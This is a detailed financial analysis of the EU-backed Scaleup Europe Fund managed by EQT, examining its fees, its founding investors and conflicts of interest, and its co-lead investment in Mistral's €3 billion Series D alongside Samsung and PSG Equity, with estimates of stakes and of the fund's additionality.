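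EQT's rates for this fund aren't public. In the spring, the two sides were still negotiating the fee, according to de la Maza, in *EU Scaleup Fund Manager Selection Imminent*, who put the normal range for large funds at 1% to 2% a year. EQT's own accounts allow a rough check. In the first half of 2026 the firm earned €1,141 million in fees, of which €28 million were late payments for earlier periods. The assets on which it charges fees grew from €142 billion in March to €155 billion in June, so about €149 billion is a reasonable average:

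(€1,141 million − €28 million) × 2 ÷ €149 billion = 1.5% a year

At that rate, a €5 billion fund would pay EQT €75 million a year, €15 million of it from the Commission. The Commission's share wouldn't rise if the fund grew, because its commitment is fixed. Over five years of investing, the fees would total 7.5% of the money committed. The real rate may well be lower, since investors in very large funds can usually negotiate, and the Commission brought €1 billion and a group of partners that EQT didn't have to find.

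The profit share could be worth far more than the fee. If the fund turned €5 billion into €10 billion and EQT received the usual 20% of the profit, EQT would get €1 billion, including €200 million from the EU's gains. If the fund only returned its investors' money, EQT would get no profit share.

EQT has also promised to commit a "significant" amount of its own capital, but gave no figure when it announced its selection. Such a commitment matters because a management fee alone rewards a firm for raising a big fund, whether or not the investments succeed. A manager with €100 million of its own in the fund has a good reason to refuse an overpriced deal, while one with €10 million might collect more in fees in a few months than it would lose in a complete failure. Neither its own stake nor the profit share gives EQT any extra reward for keeping a company in Europe, so the Commission has to rely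 on the Investment Guidelines and EQT's contracts with the companies to achieve that.

### Who joined, who left and who stayed away

The group of founding investors changed while the fund was being set up. In December 2025 it included Wallenberg Investments and BGK, Poland's state development bank, but not Allianz. By the time the EIC Fund's board chose EQT in May 2026, Allianz had joined, and BGK and Wallenberg Investments were no longer listed. Wallenberg Investments was back when the European Commission established the fund in August, but BGK was still absent. BGK had been the only founding investor from central or eastern Europe, although the fund is supposed to invest across the continent.

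No French institution has been among the founders at any stage. ActuIA called this a paradox, because France has spent six years persuading its insurers and other large investors to finance technology companies through a programme called Tibi, which has gathered more than €15 billion. Tibi may help to explain the absence, since institutions that already have a national programme have less need of a European one. The founders helped to write the rules, which is a real advantage, but EQT picks the companies, and it picked Mistral, a French company, a month after the fund was established. ActuIA's conclusion that France would have no say in the decisions overstates the founders' influence. Bpifrance also invested French public money directly in Mistral.

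The European Investment Bank isn't on any official list of founders, so it apparently put in no money of its own. It is easily mistaken for an investor because its group runs the older European Tech Champions Initiative. De la Maza also credited the group's European Investment Fund with organising the search for a manager. The Innovation Council's own announcements are a better source, and in them it consistently credits the EIC Fund's board with the selection.

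### The Wallenbergs and EQT

Wallenberg Investments, whose absence was temporary, belongs to the foundations of the Wallenbergs, Sweden's best-known business family. The same foundations control Investor AB, a listed holding company that helped found EQT in 1994 and owned roughly a seventh of its shares in 2024. EQT traces its roots to the family in its company profile. The Wallenberg group is therefore both an investor in the fund and a part-owner of EQT, which manages the fund.

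The Wallenberg group should want low fees as an investor, but it gains from high ones as a shareholder in EQT. A seventh of the assumed €75 million annual fee would be about €11 million, before EQT's costs. Such double roles are common in finance, and other investors can accept them if they know about them. The conflict would be more serious if the group had helped to choose the manager or negotiate its pay.

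The dates are compatible with a deliberate withdrawal by Wallenberg Investments, which was on the list before the applications came in, off it when EQT won, and on it again once the contracts were complete. But the company may simply not have confirmed its investment by May. The lists are also unreliable. The European Innovation Council has had two on a single web page, one with Wallenberg Investments and one without, and ActuIA still counted the family among the founders in the spring, through Investor AB. EQT and the Council gave no reason for the omission in their May announcements.

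Even if the Wallenberg company withdrew completely from the final choice, there would still be a question about its part in the preparations. The Innovation Council wrote that the prospective founders had helped to shape the fund's structure and investment framework, and the Wallenberg company was one of them by late 2025. EQT went further and said that the Commission "and fellow founding investors" had selected it. There is no evidence that the Wallenberg group favoured EQT, which was a strong candidate in its own right. It would be a modest request to ask a fund with €1 billion of EU money for a public record of who took part in which decisions, and that record would settle the matter.

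EQT's May announcement quoted praise from Commissioner Zaharieva and included a conflict-of-interest notice about the Commission. In the notice, EQT disclosed that the Commission would be an investor in the fund and might have other business with EQT, and that EQT had not paid for Zaharieva's statement.

EQT's other funds could also create conflicts of interest. Its venture and growth funds could invest in some of the same companies, so EQT has to decide which fund gets a promising deal. It could also be tempted to use the Scaleup Europe Fund to support a company that another of its funds already owns. EQT's infrastructure funds own EdgeConneX, which operates and develops some 80 data-centre sites, many of them suited to AI, according to EQT. Mistral needs a lot of computing capacity, and if it rented some from EdgeConneX, EQT would have an interest on both sides of the contract. Private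 funds normally require the manager to report such conflicts to the investors' committee, where the Commission should be able to ask about them.

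## From the fund's mandate to the Mistral investment

Mistral meets almost all of the Scaleup Europe Fund's published rules, partly because the rules are broad. The fund can buy shares in European companies at almost any stage between their first years and a stock market listing, in almost any technology a government would consider strategic. It is harder to tell how much the fund paid, and to what extent a fund of its size can lead a €3 billion round.

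### The rules

The fund's Investment Guidelines aren't public, but EQT and the European Innovation Council have described the main limits. In May, EQT wrote that the fund would buy stakes in private companies from Series B onward. The latest stage is "pre-IPO", the last rounds before a company lists its shares on a stock exchange.

To qualify for investment from the fund, a company must be in, or intend to move to, an EU country or a country associated with Pillar III of Horizon Europe, the part of the research programme that funds innovation, according to the European Innovation Council. Countries outside the EU, such as Norway, can take part by paying a contribution. The fund could therefore invest in a company based outside all of these countries if it planned to move to one of them.

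The sector rule covers almost every advanced technology. The Council's list includes AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, new materials and farming technology, and the Council says other fields can qualify. EQT added dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses.

EQT's web page for the fund gives a range of €30 million to €300 million per investment, and €500 million or more in a single company over time. The Council gives a figure of €100 million and above, including follow-on investments, which are further purchases in a company's later rounds. Both descriptions can be correct if EQT starts with, say, €40 million and adds to it as the company grows. But a company that disappoints after the first purchase may never receive €100 million from the fund, so €30 million is the more realistic minimum.

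| Rule | The fund's published terms | Mistral in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | Private companies, from Series B to the last round before a listing | Private, Series D |
| Sector | Strategic technologies, including AI | AI models and computing |
| Location | EU or associated countries | Paris |
| Size | €30 million to €300 million, more over time | Not public |
| Role | Lead or co-lead | Co-lead, with Samsung as lead |

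*Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, regards a listing as a long-term possibility but said no discussions were under way. The timing of a listing doesn't matter for the stage rule, which covers everything from Series B onward.

Mistral's round fits the fund's broader purpose less well. The Council wants the fund to provide capital in "major, European-led funding rounds", but Samsung is Korean. EQT's size limits make this hard to avoid, because €300 million would be only a tenth of Mistral's round. The fund can easily lead a €200 million round, but in a round of several billion it will normally need a larger partner, and few European investors are large enough.

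### Early positions and established companies

Zamfir (2026), in *Încep finanțările de câte 30-300 milioane EUR pentru companiile tech europene*, interviewed Christian Sinding, the chair of the fund's investment committee, in June. Sinding expected the fund to invest in 30 to 35 companies. If it reaches its €5 billion target, the average investment before fees will be:

€5 billion ÷ 35 = €143 million

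€5 billion ÷ 30 = €167 million

EQT plans to make early investments in more than half of the fund's companies and later put more money into those that do well. The rest are to be established technology companies with existing markets and a clearer path to returns.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the fund buys into 33 companies, 18 of them early, and invests €50 million in each of the 18. That uses €900 million and leaves €4.1 billion for the other 15, or about €273 million each. Most of the companies would be young, but more than four fifths of the money would be in established ones. Follow-on investments in the successful young companies would reduce that share somewhat.

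EQT wants the mix because the companies are likely to pay off at different times. A company building its first factory or testing its first drug may take ten years before investors can sell its shares at a profit. Meanwhile, the fund pays fees every year and some of its companies fail. Established companies are supposed to produce returns sooner and support the fund during that period. Early successes would also help EQT raise money for the fund, which it is doing into 2027, because new investors will look at how the first purchases have done.

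Mistral almost certainly belongs with the established companies, even though it is only three years old. It has large customers and expects $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by December. If it raises money at a higher valuation next year, the fund will be able to report a gain, but the fund's investors won't receive any cash until Mistral lists, another company buys it, or the fund finds a private buyer for its stake.

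### From ICEYE to planqc

The fund's first investment, on 5 August, was in ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites can produce images of the ground at night and through cloud. ICEYE provides complete satellite systems to seven European governments. EQT said that €450 million of the €1 billion ICEYE raised was new investment in the company, at a valuation above €10 billion. EQT did not explain the other €550 million. In rounds like this, the remainder is often loans or shares sold by earlier owners.

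The round predated the fund. *ICEYE Series F Backed By EU Scaleup Fund* (Day, 2026), a note from the ICEYE shareholder Seraphim, dates the round's announcement to June, and the EIC Fund's board had chosen EQT only on 18 May. Either EQT negotiated very quickly, or it joined on terms that others had largely settled, in which case "co-lead" overstates its role. Regulators had also yet to approve the transaction when EQT called the investment "completed".

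The second investment, on 12 August, was in Lovable, a Stockholm company that lets people build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. Lovable raised $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion. Its *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures as lead and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-lead.

EQT first invested in Lovable in its Series B round in December 2025, according to Nygaard, Englesson and Malmberg in *Why the Scaleup Europe Fund is Backing Lovable's Next Chapter*. The Scaleup Europe Fund did not exist then, so the earlier money must have come from elsewhere in EQT. That round valued Lovable at $6.6 billion, about half the valuation at which the new fund invested. EQT therefore faced a conflict of interest that is common in firms with many funds, because it used one fund to buy shares at a price that made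 an older EQT investment look good. Menlo was not an independent check on the price, because it had co-led the December round and also gained from a higher valuation. New investors such as Balderton Capital and Tencent provide some protection, although investors who join a round normally accept terms the leads have negotiated. A public explanation of how EQT handled the conflict would be better protection.

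Mistral was the third investment, as Lepke and colleagues confirmed on 8 September. The talks that the Financial Times reported in July were under way at least thirteen days before the fund legally existed. A manager can properly study a company and negotiate before its fund is ready, provided that nobody has to pay until it is. Sinding had told Zamfir in June that the investment period had effectively begun, that deals usually take months, and that the fund wanted to compete with American investors on speed. Sinding then still expected the first investments in the autumn.

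The July report means the Commission could have known about the Mistral talks when it adopted the fund's legal documents on 4 August. This makes it less likely that the investment surprised anyone in Brussels, but it is not evidence that the Commission influenced the choice.

Within a week of the Mistral announcement, the fund led a $100 million Series B for Tandem Health, a Swedish company that makes AI software for clinics, according to Tech.eu's *Tandem Health scores $100M Series B* (2026). In October it led a $250 million round for Pigment, a French maker of business-planning software, according to Tech.eu's *Scaleup Europe Fund leads $250M funding round in Pigment* (2026), whose headline terms don't include the amount the fund itself invested. Its latest known investment, dated 3 December in Tech.eu's *planqc raises Series B led by Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026), is in planqc, a Munich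 quantum-computing company that grew out of the Max Planck research institutes and is moving from development to series production.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | Round | Fund's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August | ICEYE, Finland | Series F, part of €1 billion in financing | Co-lead |
| 12 August | Lovable, Sweden | Series C, $400 million | Co-lead |
| 8 September | Mistral, France | Series D, €3 billion | Co-lead |
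| 14 September | Tandem Health, Sweden | Series B, $100 million | Lead |
| 21 October | Pigment, France | $250 million | Lead |
| 3 December | planqc, Germany | Series B | Lead |

Three of the fund's first six companies, ICEYE, Lovable and Mistral, were each worth more than $10 billion, the upper limit for a scaleup deal in the European Investment Bank study that EQT often quotes. Only Tandem Health and planqc, both at Series B, are clearly early investments. Two out of six is well short of "more than half", although EQT has more than twenty companies still to choose. The Council wants investments in all parts of Europe, and Sinding assured Zamfir's Romanian readers that their country was on the list, but none of the six has its head office in central or eastern Europe.

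Mistral poses no difficulty under the location rule, but a possible investment in ElevenLabs would test it. ElevenLabs makes AI voices and is based in London, though its founders come from Warsaw and it is expanding in Poland. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund in talks to invest in ElevenLabs* that the fund was in talks to join a round of more than $500 million, and called the company an unusual choice on paper. Britain is associated with Horizon Europe but stayed out of the EIC Fund, which the Scaleup Europe Fund is part of, so it is debatable whether a London company qualifies without moving.

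### EQT's case for Mistral

EQT explained why it bought into Mistral in the note by Lepke and colleagues, which it labelled a marketing communication. EQT earns fees from the fund, hopes to share in its profits and is still looking for investors, so it had good reason to present the purchase favourably.

Lepke and colleagues first argue that banks, hospitals, defence ministries and manufacturers have data they don't want to give to an outside supplier. They expect the market for AI that customers control themselves to grow rapidly, citing American export restrictions on the most advanced models, the rising cost of using those models, and company boards that want working systems after years of pilot projects.

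Mistral responds to this demand first with open-weight models, which customers can run themselves. It also places engineers in customers' teams to choose the tasks worth automating, connect the models to existing systems and train them further on the customer's data. Finally, it is building its own computing sites in Europe for customers that want to rent capacity without depending on the big American cloud companies.

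Lepke and colleagues believe that these activities strengthen one another. Open models make it easier for a cautious bank to start a trial. The engineers then turn the trial into something the bank uses every day, and other departments want it too. Mistral learns from each project and can reuse part of the work for the next customer, and its own computing sites lower running costs.

The reuse matters most for the price the fund paid. A software company can sell the same program to a second customer at very little extra cost, but each custom project takes up engineers' time. If each project leaves Mistral with tools that make the next one quicker, its profits can grow much faster than its staff. If every customer needs a new solution, Mistral will have to hire almost as fast as it sells, like a consulting firm, and investors rarely pay 24 times annual revenue for one. Lepke and colleagues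 assert that the work is reusable but give no figures on profit margins or revenue per engineer, the obvious way to check.

The computing sites carry a different risk because Mistral has to pay for them long before they earn anything. Its site in Borlänge, Sweden, built with EcoDataCenter, is a €1.2 billion project due to open in 2027, according to Colliander. AI chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear. Owning them is cheaper than renting only if Mistral can keep them in use.

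EQT offers to help with this part of the business. Lepke and colleagues list access to "one of the world's largest data centre franchises" among the benefits EQT brings. If Mistral rented from EdgeConneX, which EQT's infrastructure funds own, the Scaleup Europe Fund's investors would want a low rent, while EQT's infrastructure investors would want a high one.

EQT's description of Mistral's competition also contains a tension. Lepke and colleagues argue that customers are coming to value control over the AI they use more than having the strongest model, but they present Mistral as a frontier AI laboratory. Mistral can do well with weaker models than its American rivals if customers care mainly about control, but it has to keep up with much richer companies if customers also want the best performance. Colliander put Anthropic's valuation at about $965 billion and OpenAI's at $852 billion in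 September, roughly 40 and 35 times Mistral's.

In EQT's *Satellite Operator ICEYE Marks First Deal for Scaleup Europe Fund*, Victor Englesson, who co-heads the fund, named four qualities that EQT looks for: leading technology, exceptional founders, strategic relevance for Europe and global commercial leadership. Mistral has a good claim to the first three. The fourth is doubtful for now because having more than 125 customers in 20 countries, though a strong start for a young company, does not make Mistral a world leader in sales.

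EQT didn't explain why €21 billion was a fair price, and its note has no section on risks. The Lovable deal offers a rough comparison. The Next Web's *‘It’s still day zero’* (2026) put Lovable's annualised revenue at close to $600 million by the end of August:

$13.3 billion ÷ $0.6 billion = 22

The fund therefore paid about 22 times revenue for Lovable and 24 times for Mistral. The Mistral multiple uses a revenue target for December, so the price was a little higher relative to actual revenue. EQT was at least consistent, though either price could still be wrong.

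### How much of Mistral the EU owns

Neither EQT nor Mistral has published how much the fund put into the round. Mensch said Europeans supplied half of the money, which would put the fund's share below €1.5 billion. EQT's usual range of €30 million to €300 million per investment is a narrower guide, although EQT could have gone higher for a company it thinks so highly of.

The lower end is unlikely. If Samsung paid about €1 billion, as the Financial Times had suggested it might, the other 22 investors paid about €91 million each on average. A co-lead would normally pay more than the average, so something between €100 million and €300 million is a reasonable guess. At a valuation of €21 billion, the upper end of that range buys:

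€300 million ÷ €21 billion = 1.4%

The Commission's look-through share is the part of this stake that corresponds to its share of the fund. If the fund reaches its €5 billion target, the Commission's €1 billion would be 20% of it, so the Commission's part of a €300 million investment would be €60 million, or about 0.3% of Mistral. But the Commission probably still had about 40% of the fund when the fund bought its shares, based on F4 Fund's figure for early August. At 40%, its part of the same investment would be €120 million, or about 0.6% of Mistral.

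| Ticket | Share of the round | Share of Mistral | Commission's part at 20% of the fund | Commission's part at 40% of the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €30 million | 1% | 0.14% | €6 million | €12 million |
| €150 million | 5% | 0.7% | €30 million | €60 million |
| €300 million | 10% | 1.4% | €60 million | €120 million |
| €500 million | 17% | 2.4% | €100 million | €200 million |

The 40% figure will fall towards 20% if new investors take over part of the existing investments. If the fund grew to €7 billion, the highest limit that Novo Holdings (2026) mentioned, the Commission's share of a €300 million investment would be about €43 million, or 0.2% of Mistral.

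Calling Mistral or its Series D "EU-funded" is misleading. A fund partly financed by the EU co-led the round, but the EU budget supplied at most about 4% of the money if the fund invested €300 million, and less than 7% if it invested €500 million. Counting the Danish state's money in the fund and the direct investments by Luxembourg and France's Bpifrance would raise the public share, but not the EU's.

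It is also inaccurate to call the Commission a shareholder, as The Next Web did after the Lovable round. The fund holds the shares in both Lovable and Mistral, and EQT manages them. The Commission has a claim on part of whatever the fund earns. Its indirect share of Lovable would also be small. Even if the fund had supplied the entire $400 million, it would own 3% of the company, and the Commission's share would be 1.2%.

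The investment is proportionally much larger from the EU's side. Investing €300 million would use 12% of a €2.5 billion fund, so 12% of the Commission's €1 billion would depend on Mistral. If the fund reached its full €5 billion, the share would be 6%, still about twice what each company would receive if the fund were divided equally among 33.

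## PSG Equity, the American co-lead

PSG Equity is a Boston investment firm that mostly buys stakes in small and medium-sized software companies. It first invested in Mistral in October 2025, eleven months before it co-led the Series D. PSG has not disclosed how much it paid either time and has not publicly explained why it bought more.

### The firm

PSG started in 2014 as the growth equity arm of Providence Equity Partners, an American private equity firm, and later became independent, according to the trade publication Unquote. Its initials stand for its old name, Providence Strategic Growth. Growth equity investors usually buy minority stakes in companies that already have revenue, but PSG also buys majority stakes.

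In February 2025, PSG put its assets at more than $28 billion and its staff at 269, of whom 160 worked on investments. Its European business is much smaller but has grown quickly. The first European fund, run from London, raised €1.25 billion by 2021, and the second raised more than €2.6 billion by 2023. Six days after the Mistral announcement, Bloomberg reported that the third had raised over €4.4 billion, in *PSG Equity raises over €4.4 billion for software and tech bets* (2026), carried by Business Standard. Some of the money in these funds comes from outside the US. Investors in the first included state pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and rich families.

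PSG's usual method is called buy and build. According to Silicon Canals, it takes a stake in a software company that sells one product in one country, then helps it buy smaller firms and expand abroad. By October 2025, PSG had backed more than 160 companies and helped them make over 530 acquisitions. Peter Wilde, PSG's co-founder and chair, has summed up the strategy as "small software at scale".

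A typical recent example is CHR Group, whose software helps restaurants and canteens manage food safety. PSG invested in it in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises PSG Equity on Its Strategic Investment in CHR Group* (2026). Another is Xenia, which makes software for businesses with many locations. The Chicago company received $12 million. Startupim's investor directory entry, *Providence Strategic Growth (PSG)*, gives PSG's usual range as $10 million to $150 million per company. Such directories are often out of date, so the range is only a rough guide.

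### How Mistral differs from PSG's other investments

Mistral was already worth €11.7 billion when PSG first bought its shares. The top of PSG's usual range, $150 million, was about €129 million at the exchange rate of September 2026. It would have bought:

€129 million ÷ €11.7 billion = 1.1%

In a software company worth €200 million, the same money would buy a majority. PSG could then help choose the managers and decide which competitors to acquire. With 1% or 2% of Mistral, it can offer advice that the founders and several larger shareholders can ignore.

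Mistral also needs far more capital than PSG's usual companies. A maker of food-safety software can rent the few servers it needs, while Mistral is spending billions of euros on data centres and chips. And Mistral doesn't need PSG's help to expand abroad, because it already operates in 20 countries.

The investment fits some of what PSG looks for. In *PSG Equity LLP*, its entry for the British trade association UK Private Capital, the firm describes its ideal company as one with a proven product and rapid organic growth, meaning growth that doesn't come from acquisitions. Mistral's sales have grown fast. PSG had already invested in 19 companies with AI-driven business models by early 2025, though most companies of that kind build products on top of AI models and don't train large models of their own. PSG has also backed another company outside ordinary software, leading a $124 million round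 for Ramon.Space, which builds computing systems for use in orbit.

### When PSG first invested

TNW called PSG a backer "since the Series C", the round of September 2025. But PSG is not on the investor list that Mistral published for that round, which named ASML, DST Global and six existing shareholders. Caisse des Dépôts, the French state institution, reproduced the list on 11 September 2025, and Orrick (2025), Mistral's law firm, gave the same names five days later.

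A joint press release that PSG Equity (2025) published on 9 October explains the discrepancy. The two companies announced a partnership and added that PSG "will also invest" in the recently announced Series C, alongside other new investors. So TNW named the right round, but PSG joined it about a month after the announcement. Companies fairly commonly announce a round once the main investors have signed, then sell more shares on the same terms over the following weeks.

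The release does not make clear whether PSG's money was part of the €1.7 billion that Mistral had already announced or came on top of it. A year later, Mistral's lawyers still put the Series C at €1.7 billion, which suggests that PSG's money was included, although they may have been repeating the original figure. If it was included, PSG's first investment was well below €400 million, because ASML had supplied €1.3 billion and at least seven other investors shared the rest. PSG presumably invested at the Series C valuation of €11.7 billion.

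Neither company mentioned PSG having a seat on Mistral's board or an observer seat, which lets an investor attend board meetings without voting. Investors with 1% or 2% of a company often have neither.

### The partnership with PSG's software companies

Under the October 2025 agreement, Mistral and PSG planned to build Mistral's technology into the products of PSG's software companies, then about 160. They mentioned language models specialised for particular industries and AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. The agreement gave Mistral a way to reach mid-sized companies that its own sales staff would take years to approach one by one. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, said it would strengthen what Mistral offers these customers.

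Dany Rammal, who heads PSG's European business, said the firm invested because it saw Mistral as a global AI leader with clear competitive advantages and a large market, and because it wanted to support leading technology companies in Europe and elsewhere. He also expected the partnership to improve PSG's other companies. Rammal gave this explanation before the Series D, and PSG has given no other for owning Mistral shares.

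How many of the 160 companies have become customers is not public. Even if all of them had, the direct revenue would probably be modest. Suppose each paid Mistral €250,000 a year:

160 × €250,000 = €40 million

That is less than 5% of the $1 billion in annual recurring revenue that Mistral expects by December. It could grow if the software companies sold many AI features to their own customers and paid Mistral for each use.

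The partnership creates a conflict of interest inside PSG's portfolio. PSG owns majorities in some of these software companies and can influence which AI supplier they choose. Its shares in Mistral would give it a reason to prefer Mistral even if a rival's model were better or cheaper for one of them. Other shareholders in that software company would share the cost of a poor choice without benefiting from PSG's stake in Mistral.

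PSG may also have invested in Mistral as a hedge, though the holding is too small to protect the rest of its portfolio. Software companies lost much of their market value earlier in 2026 because investors feared that new AI models would replace their products, according to Business Standard. Nearly everything PSG owns is exposed to that risk, while Mistral could profit from it. But if PSG owned €300 million of Mistral shares and their value tripled, the gain of €600 million, or about $700 million, would offset a fall of only 2.5% in PSG's $28 billion of assets. Mistral might not gain at all if the models that displaced the software came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The knowledge that PSG's companies get from working closely with an AI developer is probably worth more to PSG than the hedge.

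### How much PSG invested in the Series D

PSG probably invested more than its usual $150 million limit in September 2026, though not by a huge amount. If Samsung paid about €1 billion, PSG as a co-lead probably paid more than the other investors' average of €91 million. By Mensch's figures, non-European investors other than Samsung paid roughly €500 million in total, so PSG can't have paid more than that.

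These figures are consistent with PSG investing between €100 million and €400 million, which would have bought 0.5% to 1.9% of Mistral on top of its earlier shares. PSG could have invested more than €400 million if Mensch counted its money as European, which he could have done if it came from one of the firm's European funds.

PSG may have used its second European fund for the Series C and its third for the Series D, which would have created the same conflict of interest that EQT had with Lovable. The conflict would have been much smaller if the same fund bought both times, because the same investors would have been on both sides.

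### What an existing investor's agreement on price is worth

A new investor in a private company has to worry that the sellers know something it doesn't. Existing shareholders usually receive regular accounts, so a large new investment by one of them can give newcomers some comfort. PSG had been a shareholder for only eleven months, less time than many of the others. But unlike them, it may have received direct reports from businesses using Mistral's products, through its software companies.

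Existing shareholders also gain on paper when the price goes up. Suppose PSG had bought €100 million of shares at the Series C valuation. At the Series D's €18 billion pre-money valuation, those shares would be worth €154 million, the same 54% gain as on ASML's shares. PSG could report the €54 million gain to its fund investors without selling anything. Such gains help a firm raise its next fund, and PSG was almost certainly still raising its third European fund while the investors were negotiating with Mistral. That fund reached its hard cap, the maximum size agreed with its investors, so PSG evidently had little trouble finding money. Still, an existing shareholder that is raising a fund has more reason than a new investor to welcome a high valuation.

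Since PSG was also buying, a high price would cost it money. Suppose Mistral was really worth only €15 billion before the round, and the investors paid as if it were worth €18 billion. With the new cash, the company is then worth €18 billion, and the new investors own 14.3% of it:

€18 billion × 14.3% = €2.57 billion

The round's investors paid €3 billion, so they overpaid by about €430 million, which goes to the earlier shareholders as a gain. PSG's hypothetical €100 million stake is about 0.85% of the old shares, so its part of that gain is €3.7 million. PSG loses a seventh of what it spends on new shares.

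| New shares PSG buys | Gain on its old shares | Loss on its new shares | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | €3.7 million | None | €3.7 million gain |
| €26 million | €3.7 million | €3.7 million | No gain or loss |
| €150 million | €3.7 million | €21.4 million | About €18 million loss |

The break-even point of €26 million is the amount PSG would have to invest to keep its percentage of the company unchanged. An inflated price benefits an existing shareholder that invests less than its break-even amount and hurts one that invests more. PSG's earlier stake may have been bigger than €100 million, but even a stake of €400 million would raise the break-even point to only about €103 million. As a co-lead, PSG probably invested more than its break-even amount, so overpaying would have hurt it.

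PSG's agreement is therefore better evidence of a fair price than its paper gain suggests. It is still weaker evidence than a new investor's agreement would be, because PSG can report the gain immediately, while an overpayment may not show until it sells the shares years later. If PSG bought the shares through different funds, the older fund's investors would also get the gain and the newer fund's investors the loss. PSG's profit share offers some protection, assuming the usual terms, because a firm earns that share from realized profits rather than reported ones.

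### Three leads with different aims

Samsung and the Scaleup Europe Fund had no earlier stake to mark up, apart from the small holding of Samsung's venture arm, but both had reasons to buy beyond the return on the shares. Samsung wants Mistral's models for its chip business. If the models raised the output of its factories even slightly, the savings could outweigh a loss on the investment, so Samsung could afford to pay more than a purely financial buyer. The Scaleup Europe Fund is supposed to make money for its investors, but it also has a public purpose. In its first months it was looking for prominent European companies, and Mistral was an obvious choice.

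PSG is the closest of the three to an ordinary financial investor. It has no public mission, and the partnership with its software companies is useful but not essential. Like EQT, it will eventually have to sell its Mistral shares, most easily through a stock market listing. If Mistral stays private for too long, PSG could move the shares into a continuation fund, a new fund that buys investments from a manager's older funds and lets the original investors take cash or stay in. PSG finished raising one such fund, worth $2 billion, in early 2025 to keep its stakes in six companies.

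Advent and BlackRock's clients, the round's purely financial new investors, had no existing shares to revalue and no announced business with Mistral. Their decision to buy at a €21 billion valuation is therefore the least biased evidence that the price was reasonable, although they probably had little say in setting it.

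## Whether the public money made a difference

The Scaleup Europe Fund probably made little difference to whether Mistral got its €3 billion, but it may have slightly changed who owns the company. Outsiders can't be sure of either, because both depend on what the other investors would have done if the fund had not invested.

Economists call the difference that public money makes additionality. Suppose the fund put €200 million into Mistral. If no private investor would have taken its place, all €200 million is additional. If others would have bought the same shares at the same price, none of it is additional, because the public money has crowded out private money. Investors who get fewer Mistral shares can then put their money into something else, perhaps another European company or one in the United States.

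The Next Web's *Europe is pouring tens of billions of public money into VC* calls additionality easy to articulate but difficult to maintain when public capital makes up a quarter of the market. The Scaleup Europe Fund's rules add to the difficulty because EQT invests "on market terms", as the European Commission (2026) put it in August, so a company gets nothing from the fund that a private investor couldn't also have offered. Public money is least likely to be needed in deals that private investors would willingly sign. The fund's case therefore depends on a shortage of private investors with enough money, which is much more plausible for a quantum computing company than for Mistral.

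### What the fund could have changed

The fund could have made the round larger. Good evidence would be a fundraising target that rose when EQT joined, or a gap that Mistral had struggled to fill. Sifted's *Inside Mistral’s monster fundraise and Palantir-like repositioning*, a podcast episode from the summer, already gave the size as €3 billion, the same as the final figure, while the fund was still in talks. So the target didn't rise when EQT finally joined, although Mistral may have chosen it with EQT's money in mind.

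The difference the fund made depends on how much it invested, which is not public but was probably between €100 million and €300 million. The table shows what would have happened without the fund if nobody had replaced its money, and if investors from outside Europe had. It uses Mensch's statement that Europeans supplied half of the round.

| Fund's ticket | Size of the round if nobody replaced the fund | European share of the round if non-Europeans replaced it |
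| --- | --- | --- |
| €100 million | €2.9 billion | 47% |
| €300 million | €2.7 billion | 40% |
| €500 million | €2.5 billion | 33% |

A shortfall of €300 million would have mattered to Mistral, since it is a quarter of the cost of the company's data centre project in Borlänge. But the other 22 investors, who included Nvidia, BlackRock's clients and Samsung, could have covered it by investing 11% more on average. Mistral could also have borrowed more from its banks.

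A second bidder can also push up the price. Suppose that without the fund Mistral would have had to accept a pre-money valuation of €17 billion instead of €18 billion. The new investors would then have received

€3 billion ÷ €20 billion = 15%

of the company instead of 14.3%, at the expense of the founders, the staff and the earlier investors. Only the competing offers could show whether this happened, and companies rarely publish those. The press put the valuation at around €20 billion in July and Mensch at €21.3 billion in September, a difference small enough to be rounding. A higher price would be an odd achievement for public money anyway. The fund itself pays it, and some of the benefit goes to Andreessen Horowitz and the other American firms that already held shares.

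The fund more plausibly affected ownership. Sifted reported that it was in talks to lead or co-lead the round, and it ended up as a co-lead behind Samsung. Whether it displaced a foreign investor depends on who would have invested in its place. That could have been another European investor, since ASML, which had led the previous round, and Eurazeo were both buying again. In that case the European share would still have been half. If it would have been an American or Korean investor, the fund's effect was real but small for a company of this size, since a €300 million investment would have moved up to 10% of the round, or about 1.4% of Mistral, into European hands.

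An investor can also attract others, who assume that it has vetted the company. The order in which investors committed, or their own accounts of why they did, could show whether this happened. Press reports of Samsung's and EQT's talks with Mistral both date from July, so the order is unclear. Samsung had its own reason to invest because of its chip factories, and PSG already knew the company. The fund also had little reputation, having announced its first investment only a month earlier, while Mistral already had ASML and Nvidia as backers, so if anything the fund gained credibility from Mistral.

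European public money may have mattered more when Mistral was new. The European Investment Fund (EIF) lists Mistral among its success stories on its *What we do* page, with the venture firm Headline as an early investor. The EIF invests in venture funds, so some of its money probably reached Mistral through Headline. A new company without revenue needs such help more than one with 125 large customers. Even then, Mistral's need wasn't desperate, because it raised €105 million in its seed round.

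### The dispute over Mistral

Vestbee reported on 23 July that the talks with Mistral had started a debate in the European technology business about whether the fund should make its first investment in a company that could already attract plenty of private capital. It did not name the critics, but they could have pointed out that Mistral had raised €1.7 billion a year earlier without the fund, that seven banks had lent it money, and that Microsoft had just agreed to spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure.

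The objection is also about what else the money could do. The fund led a $100 million (about €86 million) round for Tandem Health, and €300 million would pay for more than three rounds of that size. A medical software company raising its Series B has fewer other ways to raise money than Mistral does.

The Jacques Delors Centre had warned of something similar in April, before Mistral was mentioned. It wrote that with too little political steering, the fund might mainly invest in companies that suit ordinary venture investors and could raise private money anyway, while companies with more daring technology remained short of funding. It also warned that too much steering would turn the fund into a subsidy scheme and put off private investors.

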